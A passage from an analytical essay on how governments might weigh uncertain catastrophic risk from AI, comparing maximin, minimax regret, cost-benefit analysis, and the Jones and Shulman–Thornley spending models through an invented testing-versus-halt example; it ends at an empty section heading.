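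Gardiner's version avoids this paralysis because it compares worst cases and applies only under its conditions. Sunstein objected in 2024 that it helps governments least where they most need help. If a dollar would remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, everyone would pay it without needing a special rule. Real precautions usually require giving up a lot. Decision-makers then care about what is lost, so Gardiner's conditions no longer hold, and recommending maximin requires a new argument. For example, if allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst, maximin would require a ban, which few people would support.

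Some economists argue that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this is a mistake, because people facing Knightian uncertainty do not know how likely a disaster is. Giving up a great deal to avoid it would seem absurd if they knew its probability was one in a million.

Sunstein thinks such complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators usually face bounded uncertainty at worst. Once they know a range of probabilities, the objection that maximin is too cautious applies again. If a disaster has a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, literal maximin may still require a government to eliminate it at great expense. But Sunstein also says that exotic cases arise and that people are living with some of them now.

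*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the precautionary principle in a way that does not depend on complete uncertainty about the odds. People may favor precaution because they dislike not knowing the odds, or because they give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know them. The paper argues that the second attitude is the better foundation for the principle. This attitude can also support rules that give worst cases more attention without ignoring everything else. A government would still need at least a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to sacrifice to avoid the worst cases.

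### What Sunstein keeps

Sunstein accepts maximin in some circumstances. He proposes that a government without usable probabilities ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what it would lose by avoiding the worst case. Officials can often answer both questions roughly, but they need to know how much worse one outcome is than another, which a simple ranking does not show. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. The second option is reasonable if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor annoyance, but if that step is the difference between life and death, maximin, which favors the first option, looks much better.

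The two questions support compulsory testing of AI models, because the worst case is far worse than anything else on the list and the loss from testing is small. They do not settle whether to impose a halt, because the loss would also be large. Sunstein accepts that the hardest cases require judgment. He also wants officials to consider the best case, which might include what he calls miracles.

Cass Sunstein's conclusion is more precautionary than the title of his 2002 article suggests. When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he includes AI among his examples. If some precautions turn out to be excessive, he writes, "so be it". In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he called a similar idea the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and asked regulators to choose the cheapest means of achieving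 their aim.

### The claim of a legal duty

Druzin and colleagues argue from the precautionary principle that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They say treaties and courts have extended the principle from the environment to public health, making it a general principle of law. In their view, it covers AI because AI threatens irreversible harm of uncertain probability. They also argue that the right to life, which binds states under human rights treaties, includes a duty to take precautions against extinction.

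Some decisions support parts of this argument. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring deep-seabed contractors must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had not seriously assessed certain industrial risks.

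The evidence against the claim is at least as strong, and much of it appears in the article's own notes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognized the precautionary principle as general or customary law. A year later the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded that the principle applied only to the environment in general international law. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach to the relevant treaty did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues say that such a reversal lacks sufficient international support, although they favor one for AI developers, who know most about their own products.

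The duty is therefore better understood as a proposal than as settled law. Even if a court accepted it, a duty to take appropriate measures would not specify whether a government must require testing or order a halt.

The law more firmly supports a weaker claim, that states may act before the science is settled. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. European Union courts have also accepted restrictions when studies were inconclusive. A government that kept a foreign AI model off its market could cite these rulings in response to a trade complaint, though it would still have to comply with its treaties.

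### Maximin in the invented example

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting, and he describes SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. He and two co-authors had already begun to examine AI's broader risks and possible legal responses in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

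Tokson treats a regulation as justified under maximin if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. This rule is looser than maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. Under maximin, a law that makes a catastrophe less likely is no improvement if the worst outcome stays the same. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be wrong if AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms, an exception that strict maximin rules out. His case for modest safety rules is sound, but it rests more on the kind of weighing Sunstein recommends than on maximin.

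The invented example shows how much this matters. The catastrophe would cost 340 trillion dollars, and it can still happen under either measure.

| Option | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| No action | Loss of 340 trillion dollars |
| A: testing and reporting | Loss of 340 trillion plus 2 billion dollars |
| B: halt to frontier development | Loss of 343 trillion dollars |

A government that strictly follows maximin does nothing. It rejects the halt and even the testing law, because in the worst case the catastrophe happens anyway and the government has also paid for the tests. But it would pay any price below 340 trillion dollars for a measure that removed the danger completely. Maximin is therefore too lax for AI policy when measures are imperfect, and too strict when one works perfectly.

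A defender could instead assume that the threat is either harmless or certain to cause the catastrophe unless the government acts, and count the expected loss in each case. In the second case, the loss is 340 trillion dollars with no action, about 306 trillion with testing and 173 trillion with the halt, so maximin now selects the halt. The danger is the same as before, so officials could reach either answer by choosing how to describe the outcomes.

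### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another rule from decision theory that needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same situation. A government following this rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compared maximin and minimax regret using the example of a dying lake, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Officials can add iron acetate to the water, which would somewhat harm animals that drink it. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, whether the lake would recover by itself, or whether it would die anyway. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment, because the lake could die and the animals would be harmed, and −12 without it, so maximin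 favors leaving the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favors treatment.

Hansson considers maximin's answer the precautionary one, because precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret, which gives some weight to forgone benefits and can recommend a measure that may not work if going without it would do enough damage. For AI, they have the better argument, since a rule that rejects every imperfect remedy would leave a government with almost no options.

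In the invented example, with the threat either harmless or certain, the regrets are as follows.

| Option | Regret if the threat is harmless | Regret if the catastrophe is certain without action | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 167 trillion dollars | 167 trillion dollars |
| A: testing and reporting | 2 billion dollars | 133 trillion dollars | 133 trillion dollars |
| B: halt to frontier development | 3 trillion dollars | 0 | 3 trillion dollars |

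Minimax regret selects halting development by a wide margin. A government that halts needlessly wastes 3 trillion dollars, while one that does nothing about a catastrophe that is certain to occur saves that 3 trillion but forgoes 170 trillion in expected benefits.

This result assumes that the realistic possibilities include a 100 percent probability of catastrophe. If the government could rule out any probability above about 4.4 percent, minimax regret would select testing instead. At 4.4 percent, choosing testing over the halt costs about 3 trillion dollars on average, as much as a needless halt would waste. The choice therefore still depends on the highest probability considered realistic, which is disputed.

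The calculation also assumes that the halt cuts the probability by half and creates no new risks. A halt that let a hostile state take the lead could cause regret far above 3 trillion dollars.

Dominitz and Manski use weights so that a government can consider the case in which catastrophe is certain without treating it as fully realistic. They propose that if a rule selects the best action for some situation, giving that situation more weight should not change the choice. Weighted minimax regret always passes this test, but weighted maximin can fail it. In the example, with only the harmless case and the catastrophe case included, weighted minimax regret selects the halt if the catastrophe case has more than about 2.3 percent of the harmless case's weight. Dominitz and Manski insist that the weights are not probabilities, and the weights need not add up to one. But a minister choosing between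 a weight of 1 percent and a weight of 5 percent would need much the same evidence as for a probability.

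## Expected value and cost-benefit analysis

### Break-even probabilities

Under expected-value analysis, a government takes a measure if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. Officials use a version called cost-benefit analysis, which converts saved lives and other gains into money.

When officials cannot agree on the probability of a catastrophe, they can calculate how high it would have to be to justify the cost of a measure against it. Suppose a measure costs C and reduces the probability p of a loss L by a fraction r. Its expected benefit is r × p × L, which exceeds its cost when p is above the break-even probability, C / (r × L).

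In the invented example, the break-even probability for testing is 2 billion dollars divided by a tenth of 340 trillion, or about 1 in 17,000. For the halt, it is 3 trillion divided by half of 340 trillion, or about 1.8 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, the government orders testing and rejects the halt. It would do the same at any probability between the two break-even probabilities, which differ by a factor of 300, so ministers could disagree widely about the danger and still agree on the policy.

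A measure can pass this test and still be worse than an alternative. At a probability of 2 percent, the halt has an expected benefit of 3.4 trillion dollars and a net gain of 400 billion. Testing has a net gain of 678 billion at the same probability because it costs so much less. A government that could take only one of these measures should prefer testing until the probability reaches about 2.2 percent.

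The conclusion about testing also holds if testing works much less well than assumed. If it removed only a thousandth of the probability instead of a tenth, its break-even probability would rise to about 0.6 percent, which is still below 1 percent. The halt has much less room for error, especially if it creates a countervailing risk. To be worth 3 trillion dollars, it must lower the total chance of a catastrophe of this size by about 0.9 percentage points. If the halt reduces the AI danger from 4 percent to 2 percent but adds a 1.5 percent chance of an equally deadly war, the net reduction is only 0.5 percentage points, which is too small to justify the halt.

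### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

The example fixes the price of each measure in advance. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked instead how much a country should spend if more money buys more safety. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. Then AI either kills everyone or does not, and the danger is over. Spending on safety means enjoying less now but having a better chance of living out the rest of one's life. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety reduces present enjoyment by as much as it adds in expected future life.

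The probability of extinction depends on spending as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

In this formula, δ₀ is the probability if nobody spends anything, x is spending per person and N is the number of people. φ is the largest share of this probability that spending can remove, and α sets how effective spending is. The removable part shrinks exponentially as spending rises, so each additional dollar removes less than the one before.

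In his baseline, Jones assumes that the extinction risk is 1 percent and that spending on AI safety can remove at most half of it. He assumes that spending a full year's U.S. gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He values a life at 10 million dollars, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations.

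With these numbers, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The figure is high because lives are worth so much relative to annual income. After adjusting for age and discounting, Jones values the life remaining at the end of the ten years at about 120 years of consumption. Avoiding half of a 1 percent risk of losing that is worth 0.6 years of consumption, or 60 percent of annual GDP. A shortcut formula then subtracts 20 percentage points because spending works imperfectly, which leaves 40 percent. The exact answer is much lower because, as spending grows, each extra dollar reduces risk by less and giving it up hurts people more.

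| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 percent |
| Extinction risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Extinction risk is 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| Future people, as many as are alive now, also count | 29.5 percent |

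Under other assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones gives a rough test that multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake as a share of annual GDP. If the product is below 1, the country should spend nothing. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the extinction risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3.

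In the invented example, by contrast, testing is worth its cost at probabilities far below 0.1 percent, even though the catastrophe is much smaller than extinction. The results differ because the example assumes that safety spending is far more effective. In Jones's baseline, the first 2 billion dollars would remove about 0.002 percent of the danger. In the example, spending the same sum on testing removes 10 percent, more than 4,000 times as much. Neither figure was measured, so a government that wanted to use the model would need evidence of what safety spending achieves at least as much as it needed a better estimate of the danger.

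Jones tried to allow for this ignorance by running the model 10 million times with varied inputs. He drew the extinction risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from between 0 and 100 percent, and the value of a life from between 5 and 15 million dollars. He also varied how effective spending is and how many years remain. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent, because the risk was very small or spending could do little about it. When Jones raised the maximum extinction risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 percent.

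The share of zeros reflects the ranges Jones chose and his decision to treat every value within them as equally likely, so it is not an estimate of the chance that safety spending is useless. The average also may not be the best amount for a real government to spend. In each of the 10 million runs, the spender knows the true danger and the true effect of money, whereas a government has to choose one amount without knowing either.

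Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the right amount to spend but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides from August 2025, he said it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about 100 billion dollars a year. The model supports that modest claim much better than it supports 15.8 percent.

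### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones opens his paper by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, without using a model. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk from the virus of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the danger from advanced AI at least that high, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

He adds that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was fairly short, and few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would pay as much as 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

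The comparison has other weaknesses. The 0.3 percent is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it does not measure how many deaths they prevented. Much of the lost output also came from people who stayed at home because others around them were dying. People may give up far more to avoid a visible danger than voters would accept giving up to avoid one that has never happened.

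### What people would risk for the benefits

The spending model assumes that AI development goes ahead. In an earlier model (2024), Jones asked what one-time chance of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are well off. They would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction under a standard assumption that this value declines slowly as income rises, but 2 percent or less if it declines faster.

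The result changes again if AI also halves death rates by curing diseases such as cancer. Even people who cared little for extra income would then accept a risk of about 25 percent, because they would be exchanging one way of dying for another. For a government considering a halt, the forgone medical progress could therefore matter much more than the forgone income, and the 3 trillion dollars in the invented example could be far too low. According to Stanford GSB's *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones warned that none of these results were predictions or prescriptions.

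### The case for spending more without longtermism

Many arguments for preventing human extinction rest on longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity matters enormously for what people should do now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments do not need this view, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on prevention.

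"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It begins with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

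They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to lower the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

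1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people kills each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting its chance by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
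4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and officials discount it by 7 percent a year, it is worth 646 billion dollars today.

The package easily passes a cost-benefit test even with these cautious assumptions. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved. With a higher value of life, a lower discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

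The weak step is the estimate that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to picture an enormous set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That restates the estimate more vividly without giving new evidence for it. At a cost of 400 billion dollars, the package would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.06 points, so the cautious version has a fairly thin margin for error.

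The AI portion of Shulman and Thornley's proposed spending package passes a cost-benefit test by a much larger margin than the package as a whole. Most of the money would go to pandemic defenses, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their valuation, that sum is worth spending if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Their argument therefore supports safety research and modest regulation of AI quite strongly, but has little bearing on a halt that costs hundreds of times as much.

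They also argue that a democratic government cannot use the longtermist argument. If the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A government that accepted this premise might build sealed underground colonies and pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous technologies. It might raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care to fund these measures. Such a government would lose public support, because most citizens don't care that much about people who may never exist.

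A longtermist could accept this objection while still believing the premise, because the objection concerns what a democracy can sustain. Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Longtermists could also try to persuade voters to pay for projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. The government would fund those projects to the extent that people wanted them.

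### Circular A-4 and catastrophic risk

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews major US regulations. OMB sets out the method for analyzing agency rules in Circular A-4. An agency that wanted to require AI testing by regulation would have to follow the circular, but Congress could pass a law requiring testing or a halt without any such analysis.

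Critics found the first version of OMB's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, written in 2003, of little help with catastrophes. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) described cases without reliable probabilities as a major blind spot of the method and called OMB's guidance on them vague. Agencies often left such dangers out of their analyses. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no public regulatory assessment that tried to value pandemic mitigation, the prevention of bioterrorism, or the regulation of AI systems hostile to people. Some of the climate models behind federal policy did not consider extreme outcomes, and the Supreme Court had let agencies treat some small and uncertain risks as zero.

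Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment that would require agencies to quantify catastrophic risks and to add a rigorous written argument wherever the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss. The amendment would not adopt the precautionary principle, partly because cost-benefit analysis is too entrenched to replace realistically. Requiring both numbers and a written argument is sensible because it lets readers see whether a regulation rests on evidence about the danger or only on the size of the imagined harm.

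OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. While it was considering a draft, the legal research group LawAI asked it to include catastrophic and existential risks, even those far in the future. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. That same month, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Donald Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025.

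Federal agencies still had to weigh costs and benefits in late 2026. That November, Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that two writers at the Tax Law Center were arguing that OIRA should exempt tax and transfer rules from this requirement. OMB's most recent change returned agencies to guidance that predates the debate over AI catastrophe.

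Another order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* of May 2025, may make agencies more reluctant to consider unlikely disasters. Under the order, employees should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent". Its examples of bad practice include a fisheries agency that adopted a worst-case projection for a whale population even though it believed the projection was very likely wrong.

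That is a fair complaint about treating a worst case as the expected one, as Cheney's doctrine does. But a cautious official might leave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe out of an analysis altogether, which would be the opposite mistake. The order allows officials to include it, since the possibility of mass death is plainly pertinent to a rule meant to prevent it. Agency heads can also decide how far the order applies to national security work, which could include much of AI policy.

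### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The best-known objection to expected value is that a large enough promise or threat can outweigh everything else, however incredible it is. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has no weapon and asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The money is worth about one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep this promise. His expected gain is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

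One reply is that the mugger's story should become less believable as the promise grows, since a larger lie is no harder to tell. This is reasonable, but it works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, which nothing guarantees. A firmer reply is to limit how much any outcome can be worth.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis contains such a limit when it counts only people now alive. At 10 million dollars a life, the death of everyone on Earth is a loss of about 82 quadrillion dollars. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion and testing removed a tenth of it, testing would have an expected benefit of about 8 million dollars. Testing would cost 2 billion dollars, so a government using these values would reject it. If the government also counted 100,000 future people for each person now alive, the expected benefit would rise to about 800 billion dollars and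 it would approve the testing. This is why Shulman and Thornley's refusal to base policy on the longtermist premise matters in practice.

If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, the Pascal's mugging objection to regulation has little force. People reasonably fasten seat belts against much smaller risks. Opponents of AI regulation who make this objection therefore need evidence about AI showing that the probability is minute.

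The philosopher Bradley Monton offers a more direct solution in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people may ignore probabilities below some threshold, and puts his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because men of that age do not worry about that risk.

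Monton's threshold would justify refusing the mugger without changing any realistic government decision, but Buffon's would affect AI policy. If the catastrophe in the invented example had a probability of 1 in 12,000, a government using Buffon's threshold would ignore the danger, even though testing would have an expected benefit of about $2.8 billion and be worth its cost.

Any threshold also creates inconsistencies. A 1 percent danger might consist of 200 separate risks, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. A government that applied Buffon's rule to each of them would ignore the whole danger. It could apply the rule to the total instead, but then it would have to decide which dangers to group together. Repeated risks cause a similar problem. A 1 in 20,000 risk is below the threshold each time, but a government that took one every week for a century would have about a 23 percent chance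 of disaster.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every rule for weighing tiny probabilities of enormous benefits has some uncomfortable implication. Suppose a government can either save a million lives for certain or accept a 99.9 percent chance of saving a thousand times as many. The second option looks better. The government can then make a similar exchange repeatedly. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after about 20,000 of them the chance of saving anybody is only one in a billion.

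A government that always accepts a slightly lower probability in exchange for a vastly larger benefit ends up with a gamble that is almost certain to fail. To avoid this, it must either refuse such an exchange at some point or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For public policy, refusing at some point seems the least bad of the three options, and the limit on the value of outcomes has that effect. The paradox does not justify refusing early in the series, while the probability is still 1 percent or more.

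### When the expected loss has no limit

In the invented example the death toll is known, but in reality the size of the harm is as uncertain as its probability. Very large harms can dominate the calculation even when they are much less likely than smaller ones. Suppose that each time the loss grows tenfold, it becomes only five times less likely. Each larger loss then adds twice as much to the expected total as the one before. If there is no largest loss, the total grows without end and there is no expected value to compare with the cost.

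A probability distribution has a fat tail when probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that people who must learn about an unfamiliar danger from limited data cannot rule out extreme outcomes, so their estimates will have fat tails. He combined this with the common economic assumption that a little extra consumption becomes immensely valuable to people who have almost none. From these premises he derived what he called the dismal theorem, which states that society would give up an unlimited share of its present consumption to secure a small amount in the catastrophic future.

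An analyst can always avoid the infinite result by limiting how bad things can get, for example by assigning a finite value to the survival of civilization. Weitzman argued that the recommended policy may then depend mainly on that limit, about which analysts can learn very little from the data. He did not conclude that governments should spend everything on the climate.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, when the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. The second assumption also implies that society should pay any amount to avoid even the slightest chance of losing all consumption, including from an asteroid. People do not behave like this, which suggests the assumption is wrong.

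Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the expected loss is finite as long as the analysis counts only those people. But Weitzman's practical warning still applies when the probability of the AI catastrophe is 1 percent. Suppose the catastrophe usually kills 34 million people, but one in every 300 such catastrophes kills everyone. The overall chance of extinction is only about 1 in 30,000, yet including it raises the expected benefit of the halt from 1.7 trillion dollars to just over 3 trillion, which makes the halt worth its cost.

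An analyst who used only the typical death toll would reject the halt, while one who agreed on everything else but included the extreme case would support it. A government that relies on expected value should publish the results with and without the most extreme outcomes, so that ministers know when the decision depends on one uncertain number. At 1 percent, the typical death toll alone is enough to justify testing, so including the extreme case doesn't change that decision.

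### Several catastrophes at once

A government that faces several dangers can also go wrong by applying the rule to each one separately. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck consider a society threatened by dangers such as nuclear terrorism, a deadly virus and climate change. They show that the society should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

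Each large precaution leaves people poorer, which makes the next one a greater sacrifice. Suppose there are five dangers, and preventing each would cost a quarter of national income and bring a benefit worth 30 percent of it. Each precaution passes a cost-benefit test when officials consider it alone, but all five together would cost more than the country earns. After paying for three, people would be so poor that giving up another quarter of the original income would mean going without food, so the fourth precaution would no longer be worth it.

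The benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe also depends on other dangers, because saving people is worth less if a nuclear war is likely to kill them a few years later. Jones notes that his model can include such dangers by giving less weight to the future, and he expects them to change his results little as long as they are small.

This failure depends on the size of the costs, so it can occur whether the probability is 20 percent, 1 percent or one in a billion. It would affect a government that took Jones's baseline literally and repeated the calculation for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, because three programs at 15.8 percent of GDP each would take almost half of national income. It would also affect a government facing 100 separate threats like the one in the invented example, each with a probability of 2 percent. A halt would pass the test for each threat, at the same impossible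 total cost as under Cheney's doctrine.

The remedy is to compare whole packages of measures, counting what the country has already given up before adding the next one. Shulman and Thornley partly do this by adding up the cost of their measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI before comparing it with the benefit. Their measures would cost 400 billion dollars over ten years, a little over 0.1 percent of American GDP a year, so they barely affect one another's value. Officials can also judge testing that costs 2 billion dollars on its own, but before ordering a halt that costs 3 trillion they need to know what else the country is paying to prevent.

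## The view that AI extinction probabilities should not guide policy

Ministers who use a break-even probability don't have to name an exact figure, but they still have to judge whether the probability of the danger is above it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can give them a sound basis for that judgment when the danger is human extinction caused by AI. The two computer scientists accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they don't mind researchers or companies doing so, but they object when a government uses the numbers to justify restrictions.

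### Past cases, theory and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ask for evidence before acting on a forecast of AI extinction, as anyone would if two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years. In their view, a forecaster can convince a skeptic only with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and forecasters of AI extinction have none of these.

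Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases, since their estimates might vary by only 20 percent depending on which drivers they count as similar. Political events are harder to group, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone can be grouped with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI extinction, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

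A theory can make up for a lack of observed cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs, but even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control that AI.

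Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only cite a good record of predicting other events. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and no one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction.

### The scoring argument

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on mathematical grounds that a forecaster with a good record may still overestimate rare events by a factor of thousands, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize this mistake. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and another puts it at one in a million, the first may be making this mistake even with the better record.

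The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, and a cautious one, who also knows it but never reports less than 1 percent. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

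Only about one event in 100 has a true probability below 1 percent, and on those events a cautious forecaster who never goes below 1 percent scores only slightly worse on average than a perfect forecaster. Chance can easily hide such a small difference. If the cautious forecaster's lowest forecast is ε, the number of forecasts needed to detect the difference grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, the perfect forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better.

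These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on 99 questions out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under the logarithmic score, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. A tournament could include that many questions. The problem that is harder to solve is that nobody knows whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI extinction.

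Forecasters who underestimate a rare event can receive a very large penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite if they gave zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who are unsure will report the upper end of their range, but they concede in a note that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million should report about 0.5 percent. That figure is not inflated, and it is the right one to use in an expected-value calculation.

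Proponents of this view have a better case when they argue that the people giving estimates are self-selected. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large such effects can be. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to a similar question was 16.2 percent and the median 5 percent, although differences in wording and date also explain part of the gap.

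Forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the danger too. Narayanan and Kapoor set those reasons aside because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so must defend them. That is a defensible way to assign the burden of proof, but a government that wants the most accurate estimate has to look for errors in both directions.

### The 2022 tournament and what followed

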